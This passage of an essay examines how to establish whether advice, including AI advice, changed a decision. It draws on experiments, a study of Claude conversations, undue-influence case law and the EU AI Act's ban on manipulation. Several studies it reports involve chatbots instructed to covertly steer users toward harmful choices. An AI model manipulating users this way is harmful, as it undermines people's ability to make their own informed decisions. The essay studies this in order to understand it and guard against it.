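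An average effect close to zero can also hide large changes in individual decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Participants were randomly assigned to discuss the question with OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5, discuss it with another participant, or get no advice. The average donations were £25.8, £28.3 and £30.4 respectively, with no statistically significant differences. Yet a few people changed their donation a lot from the amount they had first named. After talking to another participant, one changed it by £97 and another by £72 in the opposite direction. They may have changed their minds for their own reasons, but the group averages would be much the same if their advisers had caused the changes.

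The experiment also shows how hard it is to reconstruct what an AI adviser would have recommended. When Maier and colleagues asked the model the donation question directly 20 times, it gave the whole £97 to charity every time. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.7, close to the £35.9 that human advisers suggested. An investigator who later reran the model without the user's side of the conversation would get different advice from what the user received.

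### Watching the same person twice

These ranges would shrink to a single figure if researchers could watch the same trustee make the same decision with and without advice. The nearest practical approach is that of the Dane County trial, which gave a judge a risk score in some cases and not in others.

Raji and Liu suggest that a judge who wants to be consistent might infer patterns from the scores and apply them to cases that come without a score. A trustee could do the same with surveys. Suppose she would sell 30% of buildings if she had never seen a survey, and she sells 60% of the buildings that come with one. If the surveys teach her to look for rust stains, she may sell 45% of the buildings that come without one. A trial comparing buildings with and without surveys would then show an effect of 15 points, although the surveys raised her sales of surveyed buildings by 30 points.

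Raji and Liu raise this possibility but leave it out of their model, in which a judge's unadvised decisions never change. They also explain why the trial's evidence does not rule it out. Kosuke Imai and colleagues, who ran the trial, found no significant sign that one case had affected another. But their method reshuffled the order of the cases and kept the share of cases with scores the same, so it could not detect an effect of that share.

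As a remedy, Raji and Liu recommend showing the score to some judges in every case and to others in none. This protects the unadvised decisions, but then no judge decides both with and without the score, so researchers must go back to comparing groups.

### When the principal has already objected

Sometimes the principal has already said what she wants. Lukes observes that open conflict supplies the counterfactual "ready-made", because if A and B want different things and A prevails, we can assume that B would otherwise have got their own way. Suppose the minutes show the trustee arguing on Tuesday for keeping the building, and on Friday she signs the adviser's contract to sell it. Unless something else happened in between, she would probably have kept it without the adviser's influence.

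When the adviser and the trustee agree from the start, the minutes contain no opposing positions to compare. Lukes thinks this partly explains why so many theorists mistakenly treated observable conflict as essential to power. Without conflict, an investigator needs indirect evidence, such as Crenson's comparison of polluted cities.

The political scientist Raymond Wolfinger objected that when people don't do what a theory predicts they would do if left alone, we can't tell whether someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong. The objection applies equally to a computer model that predicts a trustee's choices from her past ones. If the model correctly predicts 80 in 100 of the choices she makes without advice, its predictions will be wrong about 20 in 100 times even when no adviser has influenced her. Lukes replies that difficulty in showing that someone exercised power is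 no reason to conclude that nobody did.

Lukes also borrows a method from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci: watching what people do when the usual pressure on them lifts. Gramsci's example was the Church, which lost many of the faithful when the French Revolution cut them off from it. Lukes adds how Czechs reacted in 1968 when their government relaxed its control. With an adviser, the pressure would lift during a holiday or a system failure. Suppose a trustee has agreed with all of an AI system's recommendations to sell, then starts keeping buildings during a month when the system is down. Her earlier agreement then looks less like her own opinion. But Lukes calls this kind of evidence instructive, not conclusive, and the trustee might also be keeping buildings because she no longer feels able to decide without help.

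### Recording a choice before the advice

Researchers can record a person's earlier view by asking for an answer before giving any advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made 50 predictions, each before and after seeing what AI advisers predicted. One measure was the "switch fraction", the share of cases in which a person switched from their first answer to the AI's. This measure also misses influence when the person already agrees with the adviser. If a trustee's first answers match the adviser's 80 times in 100, her switch fraction cannot exceed 20%, even if she would sign anything the adviser sent.

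Recording a first answer can also affect the second. People may stick to their first answer to be consistent, which makes the advice look less influential than it would have been. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people saw their first choice already filled in after the AI's message and could confirm or change it, so keeping it took the least effort. But some people will change their answer on a second look without any advice, so a researcher who credits every change to the adviser will overestimate the advice's effect. The 2026 experiment allows a partial check, because in one group the AI sometimes replied only "No advice available", and changes after that reply show how often people reconsider without help.

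In the donation experiment, only the people who were about to get advice named an amount beforehand. The two groups therefore differed in two ways, and stating a preference may have had its own effect.

Asking for the trustee's own view first also prevents what happened in case C, because it makes her do the analysis that the letter would have led her to skip. The researcher then has an accurate record of what she thinks after doing the analysis, but cannot tell from it whether she would have done it without being asked.

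People also usually have to choose an option in their first answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people are less willing to admit ignorance when they have an AI's answer, even if it is wrong and they earn money for being right. Without the letter, the trustee might have decided to wait until she knew more, which a form with boxes only for "sell" and "keep" would not record.

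A comparison group helps separate the adviser's influence from second thoughts, if that group gets no advice. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, recorded the preferences of 233 people before and after they talked to a chatbot about imaginary problems. Some of the problems were emotional, such as how to handle a conflict, and each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional cases, people moved to a harmful option 42.3% of the time when the chatbot secretly aimed to steer them, and 41.5% when it also had a set of psychological tactics. The rate was 12.8% in the comparison group, but that group also got advice, from a neutral chatbot that tried to help.

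But the neutral chatbot also gave advice, and people who talked to it moved to the best option in 28.2% of cases. The gap of about 30 points therefore compares harmful advice with helpful advice. Some of the 12.8% might have moved to a harmful option after thinking again alone, and some might have avoided it if they had not talked to the neutral chatbot. The experiment cannot settle this because it had no group without a chatbot.

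### Asking people what they would have done

The easiest method is to ask. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested this method soon after ChatGPT appeared. They asked the chatbot several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers along with a dilemma about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, someone can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge.

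People's judgments followed whichever answer they had read, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority view. When asked, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

There was no unadvised group, but random assignment makes it possible to check people's reports of what they would have judged without advice. Those who read an argument for the sacrifice and those who read one against it should, on average, have had the same views beforehand. If they could discount the effect of the advice, their reports would be about the same in both groups. Instead the reports differed according to the advice, in most comparisons about as much as the actual judgments did.

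Suppose 200 trustees are randomly split into two groups of 100. The first group gets a letter saying "sell" and the second a letter saying "keep". Later, 70 in the first group and 30 in the second say they would have sold without any letter. If the true number is the same in both groups, this gap means at least 40 of the 200 must be wrong. For instance, if 40 in each group would really have sold, at least 30 in the first group and 10 in the second have misjudged themselves. The answers don't show which trustees these are.

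The participants in the trolley experiment were less confident about other people. Only 67% thought that the others would have judged the same without advice. One weakness is that Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people who could correctly say afterwards what the advice had been and who had given it. Filtering people after they had read the advice may have left two groups that were no longer alike.

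Newer studies also find that people misjudge what has influenced them, though not always. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products after reading a description, and again after each of two additions, customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews. Whichever addition came first tended to set their opinion, and only the customer reviews could change an opinion already formed. People consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more. Their reports of what influenced them may partly reflect which source they respect.

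Self-reports seem more reliable when comparing groups. In the fund experiment, people rated the influence of the advice at 3.39 out of 5 on average with either chatbot and 2.83 with a lay person, the same order as the actual effects. The people whom Rahman and colleagues exposed to arguments about their own lives also changed their rankings more and reported more influence. But in the donation experiment, people found the chatbot's advice far more convincing than another person's and gave about the same amount. And in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, 86.4% of those who discussed emotional problems with the first manipulative chatbot found it helpful, compared with 87.1% for the neutral one.

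People may be better at describing how advice entered their thinking than at guessing what they would have done without it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) asked participants after each case which of eight kinds of influence the AI had had. Those who got a recommended treatment were more likely than those who got other kinds of advice to say it had given them an initial plan or made them doubt their own. Similar answers from the trustee would be evidence of how the advice influenced the decision, which the dependence test ignores.

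Experts can misjudge how well they would have done without advice. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) expect radiologists who use AI to look for cancer to overestimate their own unaided accuracy, because experts tend to be overconfident. After an error, hindsight also makes it easy for them to believe they would not have made the mistake alone.

The cases that come up for review are also unrepresentative. Lehner and Yeo give an invented example in which, in 1% of scans, an AI causes a radiologist to miss a cancer she would have found, and in 2.5% it causes her to find one she would have missed. Because hospitals investigate missed cancers far more often than correct diagnoses, they assume that reviewers notice 80% of the misses and 1% of the discoveries. The files would then contain 32 harmful cases for every helpful one, although the helpful ones are two and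 a half times as common. Likewise, a fund that waits for a bad sale before asking what its trustee would have done will get a misleading picture of its adviser.

### Reading the conversations

AI advisers usually leave a full transcript of what they and the principal said, which human advisers usually don't. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, draws on 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. An automated tool rated the conversations without showing the researchers users' raw messages.

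The study looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, to hand over a moral judgment, or to hand over an action that ought to express their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, though rates were higher when people discussed matters such as relationships. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

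In a separate sample of conversations that users had sent feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe cases became more common. The mix of people sending feedback may have changed over that time, so the trend does not show that the models got worse. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, which is another reason not to treat satisfaction as a sign that people are still making their own decisions.

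These rates measure a potential, because a transcript rarely shows what users valued beforehand or did afterwards. A few users did come back, and some of them regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". Hindsight may have shaped these self-reports, but they are rare cases of people disowning a decision they had carried out themselves.

*Who's in Charge?* deliberately does not count every change of behaviour as a loss of power. By its definition, people lose power when their beliefs become inaccurate or when their judgments or actions stop matching their values. The trustee in case A, whom a true survey persuaded to sell, therefore loses no power. The trustee in case C seems to lose none either, if selling suits her values and she has no false beliefs about the building, even though she left the judgment to the adviser. The study's rates do not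 measure how many users decided for themselves in the sense at issue here.

A transcript can still give some evidence of what the principal would have chosen without advice. If the trustee opens by writing that she plans to keep the building and wants a second opinion, and the conversation ends with a draft contract of sale, her first message records the view she held before the advice. If she opens with "what should I do?", the transcript contains no earlier view to compare with the sale.

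## How do courts and lawmakers use the test?

In civil disputes, a judge has to decide what a person would more likely than not have chosen, whereas a researcher who can't tell can report a range. English judges have faced this question when wives who mortgaged the family home for a husband's business later said that he had misled or pressured them. They have disagreed about whether it matters that the wife would have signed anyway.

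### A signature she would have given anyway

The Court of Appeal's *UCB Corporate Services Ltd. v Williams* (2002) concerns Christine Williams, who owned a house in Aberdare, Wales, with her husband Peter. Peter's family ran a garage with a Toyota franchise. In 1991 Toyota threatened to withdraw the franchise unless the family extended the showrooms, at a cost of about £500,000. Their bank, NatWest, refused to lend the money because it doubted the plan made commercial sense. Peter's father, Jack, persuaded the other partners to go ahead, and he found a new lender, UCB, which offered £700,000 if the partners paid off NatWest and mortgaged their homes.

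Christine Williams had no part in the business. She signed the mortgage at a meeting where a solicitor warned that the families could lose their homes if the firm missed its repayments. The solicitor did not explain that the firm's total borrowing would rise to £700,000 or suggest that she get her own advice. Her husband had let her believe that the firm was only changing banks and that she ran no greater risk than before. The business later failed, owing UCB about £1.1 million, and UCB sued for the money and the house.

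The trial judge found that Peter Williams had misled his wife by what he left out and exercised *undue influence* over her. Undue influence means obtaining someone's consent by improper persuasion, so that it would be unfair to treat the consent as freely given. The judge then asked whether the wife would still have signed if she had known all the relevant facts and been free to decide for herself.

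She said that she would not have signed, but the judge concluded that she would have. The marriage was unhappy, yet she trusted her husband completely with money, and the judge thought she would still have trusted him if she had known the facts. She also expected him to support her and the children from the business. Jack Williams had persuaded everybody else, including her sister-in-law, who signed "against her better judgment" after a heated argument with her own husband. The judge ruled for UCB, partly because of the conclusion that she would have signed anyway.

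The Court of Appeal accepted the finding that she would have signed anyway, but held that it did not matter. Lord Justice Jonathan Parker, with whom the other two judges agreed, saw no reason why a husband who had obtained his wife's consent by fraud should escape the consequences by showing what she would have done if he had been honest. The fraud had "deprived the wife of the opportunity to make such a choice", and this loss gave her the right to undo the transaction as against him.

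Under the dependence test, the mortgage was the wife's own decision, just as the sale in case C was the trustee's own decision. The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result by looking at what the husband's conduct had prevented her from doing.

The judges still found the counterfactual useful. They drew on *Downs v Chappell*, an earlier case in which the buyers of a bookshop had relied on false profit figures. The trial judge there dismissed the claim because the buyers had not shown that they would have refused the shop if they had seen the true figures. The appeal judges said this was the wrong question because nobody had told the buyers the truth. What the buyers would otherwise have done was relevant only to how much they had lost. The dependence test could likewise be used to screen for whether an adviser had cost the fund money, but not to determine who had decided.

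Christine Williams's victory was incomplete because her husband, not UCB, had wronged her. She could resist UCB's claim only because the lender should have realised that something might be wrong and had taken no steps to check that she understood the mortgage. UCB also argued that it could take over NatWest's older rights against the house because it had paid off NatWest, and the Court of Appeal sent that question back to the trial judge.

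### The rule in Aboody

The trial judge had taken the extra question from *BCCI v Aboody*, a 1990 Court of Appeal decision that also involved a wife and a bank. The judges in that case suggested that, at least in ordinary circumstances, a court should not set a transaction aside if the person challenging it would probably have entered into it anyway.

This rule has some merit. If Christine Williams would have accepted the risk with full knowledge of it, undoing the mortgage leaves her better off than if her husband had been honest. The lender, which did not deceive her, bears the cost.

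The objection to the rule is that it protects people less the more deeply someone influences them. Suppose two husbands hide the same facts about the same loan. The first wife is wary of her husband's business ideas and would have had a 30% chance of signing if she had known the facts. The second wife has always done what her husband suggests about money and would have had a 90% chance. Under the rule in *Aboody*, the first wife keeps her house and the second loses hers, although the second was far easier to deceive. The trial judge in the Williams case reasoned this way, citing the wife's "implicit trust and confidence" in her husband as a reason to think that she would have signed.

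There is nothing wrong with trusting a husband, and a judge who imagines the wife in *Aboody* without her years of trust has to guess at the choices of a quite different person. This is a problem for any defence of *Aboody* that relies on removing the trust as well as the deception. The same problem arose with the trustee who had signed without reading for ten years.

Her barrister argued more narrowly that if she had known the facts, she would have realised that her husband had deceived her and would have stopped trusting him. Whether this is right depends on how she would have learned the facts. If he had told her everything from the start, there would have been no deception to discover. If an independent solicitor had told her after he had misled her, she might well have stopped trusting him. The trial judge did not specify which situation to imagine, and under the Court of Appeal's rule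 no judge has to choose between them.

That rule is based on a phrase from *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt*, an earlier decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Lord Browne-Wilkinson called undue influence of this kind "a species of fraud" and wrote that its victim may have the transaction set aside "as of right". The Court of Appeal took "as of right" to mean regardless of other considerations, including what the victim would otherwise have done. UCB's barrister answered that *Pitt* had overruled a different part of *Aboody*, the requirement that victims show the transaction was clearly bad for them.

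UCB had a point, because Lord Browne-Wilkinson was describing someone whom undue influence had "induced" to act, and UCB's whole case was that the influence had not induced her to sign. The Court of Appeal treated inducement as depending on what actually led her to sign. The judgment does not define this kind of causation, but accounts of preemption show that one cause can bring about a result even when another would have done so without it.

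### Without the lie, or with the truth?

The High Court's *Naidoo v Barton* (2023), a dispute over a family's property, includes a summary of the rules on false statements that puts more weight on the counterfactual. A false statement must have influenced the person who relied on it, though it need not have been their only reason for making the contract. The claim fails if the person would have made the same contract without the statement. But the judge should not ask what the person would have done if they had learned the truth.

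The two questions can have different answers. Suppose an adviser tells the trustee that repairing the frame will cost £5 million, knowing that the real figure is £3 million, and she sells the building. If the adviser had said nothing about the repairs, she would have kept it. If the adviser had told her the real figure, she would still have sold, because the fund can't afford £3 million either. The lie therefore changed her decision compared with silence, but not compared with the truth. Under the rule in *Naidoo* she can have the contract set aside.

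The trial judge in the Williams case asked the second question, so that approach was wrong even by this more counterfactual standard. The Court of Appeal went further and held that it made no difference what the wife would have done if her husband had not misled her.

Judges can also look at the relationship and the result instead of reconstructing the choice. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001). In the High Court's summary, a court will normally infer undue influence if someone trusted another person to manage their finances and then made a deal that calls for explanation, unless the other person produces evidence against it. A trustee who signs whatever her adviser sends has that kind of trust. Her sale to a stranger at the market price needs no special explanation, but a sale to the adviser's brother below that price does.

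Independent advice can count against the inference but doesn't settle the matter, because, as Lord Nicholls pointed out in *Etridge*, a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone's influence. The court asks whether the outside advice had "an emancipating effect". The independent adviser has to explain the deal's nature and consequences clearly but doesn't have to approve of it. The second engineer's advice in case A therefore helps to show that the decision was the trustee's, even if that engineer would have kept the building.

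### Led but not driven

English courts apply a different standard to wills, where only coercion counts as undue influence. The Court of Appeal set out this rule in *Rea v Rea* (2024). Anna Rea had left her house to the daughter who lived with her and looked after her, and her three sons argued that the daughter had exercised undue influence.

The classic statement on pressuring a testator is Sir J. P. Wilde's direction to a jury in the 1860s. He said that a testator "may be led but not driven". Relatives may appeal strongly to the testator's affection, gratitude or pity, but they may not overpower the testator's will "without convincing the judgment". This resembles the proposal that a decision stays with the principal if the advice works through the principal's reasoning, but Wilde's rule gives the persuader more freedom because it allows appeals to pity and gratitude.

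Talk alone can be coercive. Another judge, Sir James Hannen, told a jury in 1885 that someone in the last days of life may be so weak that just being talked to tires them into agreeing to anything. His test was whether the testator, if able to speak freely, would say "this is not my wish, but I must do it". This test is also counterfactual, but it concerns what the testator would say about the will, while the dependence test concerns what the testator would have written if left alone.

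To invalidate a will, a challenger must show that someone with power over the person making it used that power, and that the will resulted. If the standby adviser of case E had been a relative hoping for a legacy, the will would stand, however ready the relative was to step in. The challenger must also show that undue influence is more probable than any other explanation. According to the Court of Appeal, judges may often start by treating undue influence as unlikely, because people who hope to inherit are more likely to rely on affection, gratitude or persuasion than on coercion.

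In the United States, the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law that courts often follow. Under section 8.3 of its *Restatement (Third) of Property*, undue influence invalidates a gift or will if it "overcame the donor's free will" and led the donor to make a transfer that the donor would not otherwise have made. The rule therefore covers both how the influence worked and whether the transfer depended on it. The section's rules on threats and fraud involve different wrongful acts but also require that the donor would not otherwise have made the transfer.

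The English and American formulas give different results if a daughter bullies her mother into leaving her a house that the mother had always meant to leave her. Under the wording of the *Restatement*, the will is valid because the mother would have made it anyway. Sir J. P. Wilde's direction requires a will to be the product of the testator's own volition and not a record of someone else's, so the mother's will seems to be invalid under it.

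The American rule is easier to defend for wills than *Aboody* was for mortgages. When the Court of Appeal freed Christine Williams from her mortgage, she could decide again what to do with her house. A testator can't decide again after her death, so if a mother wanted her daughter to have the house, striking down the will defeats her wishes. Proving those wishes is difficult, though, because the daughter who bullied her mother may also be the main witness to what her mother wanted.

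### Manipulation by AI

The European Union's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, also combines dependence with other conditions. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans anyone from marketing or using an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
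2. It aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. It thereby causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

The third condition is the dependence test, and the others exclude useful advice that would meet it. An AI system that truthfully reports corrosion may change a trustee's decision, but it meets neither of the first two conditions.

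The wording of this ban has not changed since lawmakers adopted it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026, but only to add bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Point (a) is unchanged in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

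The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out its interpretation of the ban. They do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively. Under the guidelines, lawful persuasion is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it. It may appeal to emotions as well as to reason. People can also consent to subliminal techniques, for instance in an app that openly uses them to teach a language faster. Manipulation is usually covert and leads people to decisions they might not have made if they had been "fully aware of the influences at play".

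That last phrase introduces a different comparison from the one in the Act. To apply it, a regulator leaves the message in place and imagines that the person knows how it works. For the chatbot that Rahman and colleagues tested, a regulator could ask whether people would still have moved towards its ranking of drug companies if they had known that it would have fitted any other ranking to their lives just as readily. (Knowing is not always enough, because the ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist.)

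The guidelines also list "personalised manipulation" as a manipulative technique, meaning highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data. Drawing on EU consumer law, they add that accurate information can mislead if it is presented in a distorting way. So an AI surveyor that reported the corrosion and the worn-out lift, but hid the waiting tenant and the new railway station, could fall under the ban if the harm was significant.

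### Likely effects on an average person

Enforcing condition 3 literally would require proof of what particular people would have done. The European Commission's guidelines require only a "plausible" causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm, and the effects need not have happened yet as long as they are likely. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts this link as a fifth condition in addition to the guidelines' four.

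The Commission takes this approach from the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which bans practices that can make consumers take decisions they would not otherwise have taken. A national authority judges how a practice would be likely to affect the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Nobody has to prove that the practice changed any consumer's behaviour, and because the test isn't statistical, the authority doesn't have to show that it would sway a certain percentage of people. In 2024 the Court of Justice added that the average consumer may still have cognitive biases.

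For AI, the corresponding benchmark is the average individual in the group that the system targets. But an AI adviser may say something different to each person, in which case the average response reveals little about the effect of any one conversation. The Commission therefore allows authorities to examine the effect on specific individuals where the average is hard to apply. These cases again raise the problem of knowing what a particular person would otherwise have decided, but the authority only has to show that the technique could undermine that person's free choice and that significant harm is likely.

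Experiments that compare groups suit the average standard because they can show that a system moves people towards a harmful choice more often than some alternative does, without identifying whose choice it changed. The standard also suits a ban on products, since a regulator has to act before every customer has made a decision. It is less suitable for settling whether a particular trustee made the decision to sell, because the Act could ban a system whose user would have sold anyway, or allow one that did change its user's mind.

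The last condition, significant harm, widens this gap. The European Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It considers the chatbot outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. Such a chatbot could change someone's choice without engaging their reasoning and still be legal.

The ban doesn't require intent either. The guidelines give the example of a wellbeing chatbot that encourages vulnerable users to exercise without rest or water, although its provider wanted them to be healthy. The ban applies if the provider hasn't taken proper precautions and some users are likely to follow the advice and suffer serious harm. A system that only occasionally gives false information by mistake may not be banned, particularly if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards.

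### The biased supervisor

In a dismissal dispute, one manager may have given the advice and another made the decision. The US Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) concerned Vincent Staub, a hospital technician and army reservist. On the facts the jury accepted, two supervisors resented his military duties. One of them, Janice Mulally, gave him a disciplinary warning, which Staub said relied on a rule that did not exist. The other, Michael Korenchuk, later told Linda Buck, the vice president of human resources, that Staub had broken the terms of the warning. Buck read Staub's personnel file and fired him. She had nothing against reservists, but she did not ask Mulally about Staub's complaint that the original accusation was false.

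American lawyers call this a "cat's paw" case, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire. The jury awarded Staub $57,640. An appeals court overturned the award, holding that the supervisors' bias counted against the hospital only if Buck had relied on them blindly, and that she had not, because she had looked beyond what they said.

The Supreme Court rejected that rule. An employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends the act to lead to a dismissal, and the act is a *proximate cause* of the dismissal, one connected directly enough with the harm. Buck's own judgment was also a proximate cause, but an injury can have several. Otherwise, the justices reasoned, an employer could protect itself by giving the power to dismiss employees to an official who knew none of them and read only files written by biased supervisors.

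An investigation by the person who decides does not automatically protect the employer. The supervisor's biased report may still be a cause of the dismissal if that person takes it into account without establishing that the dismissal was fully justified apart from the supervisor's recommendation. The employer is not liable if it proves that the investigation led to dismissal for reasons unrelated to the report. The justices sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the difference between their rule and the jury instructions called for a new trial.

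The employer can therefore still use a counterfactual as a defence. Under the statute, an employer escapes liability by proving that it would have taken the same action if the employee had not been in the military. This comparison removes the unlawful motive but not the possibility of an honest report. If Staub had really left his desk without telling a supervisor, an unbiased supervisor might have reported him too, and the hospital could have argued that Buck would have fired him anyway.

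### The four sales under these rules

If the adviser is honest and uses no improper pressure, none of these rules undoes any of the trustee's four sales, including B and C, where she signed without reading. A sale can therefore be legally sound even though someone else in effect decided on it.

To see where the rules differ, suppose the adviser does something wrong. For the contract rules, the trustee trusts the adviser, who secretly works for the buyer, and the buyer knows it. For the wills rules, the trustee owns the building herself and a relative wants to inherit it. In A and D, the relative's arguments or her own thinking convince her, and in B and C she gives in to unbearable pressure. For the AI Act, the adviser is an AI system that uses deception to obtain sales, and the sales are likely to cause the owners heavy losses. For the *Staub* rule, she dismisses the building's caretaker,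 a reservist, based on a hostile supervisor's report.

| Rule | A: checks, changes her mind | B: unread or under pressure, would have chosen otherwise | C: unread or under pressure, same choice anyway | D: works it out, same choice anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, *Aboody* | Probably stands | Set aside | Stands | Stands |
| Contracts, Court of Appeal in 2002 | Probably stands | Set aside | Set aside | Stands |
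| Wills, England | Valid | Invalid | Probably invalid | Valid |
| Wills, *Restatement* | Valid | Invalid | Valid | Valid |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Probably no breach | Breach | No breach from this sale alone | No breach |
| Dismissal, *Staub* | Not liable if independently justified | Liable | Not liable if the employer proves it would have dismissed him anyway | Not liable |

The entries for case A differ most from the dependence test, under which the trustee lost the decision because she learned from the survey. A court would ask whether her own checks had freed her from the adviser's influence, and on the frame they probably had. The result could be different if she had relied on the adviser for the price, which the second engineer did not check.

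All the rules give the same answer for case B, and for case D if the investigation is honest. They differ on case C, where the result often depends on who has to prove what the advised person would have done. Under *Aboody*, the evidence had to show that the wife would probably have signed anyway, so she won if it was evenly balanced. The employer in *Staub* carries the same burden. The *Restatement* makes what the donor would otherwise have done part of the definition of undue influence, so the person challenging the will would normally have to prove it. A will that a relative obtained by bullying would therefore stand if the evidence were evenly balanced.
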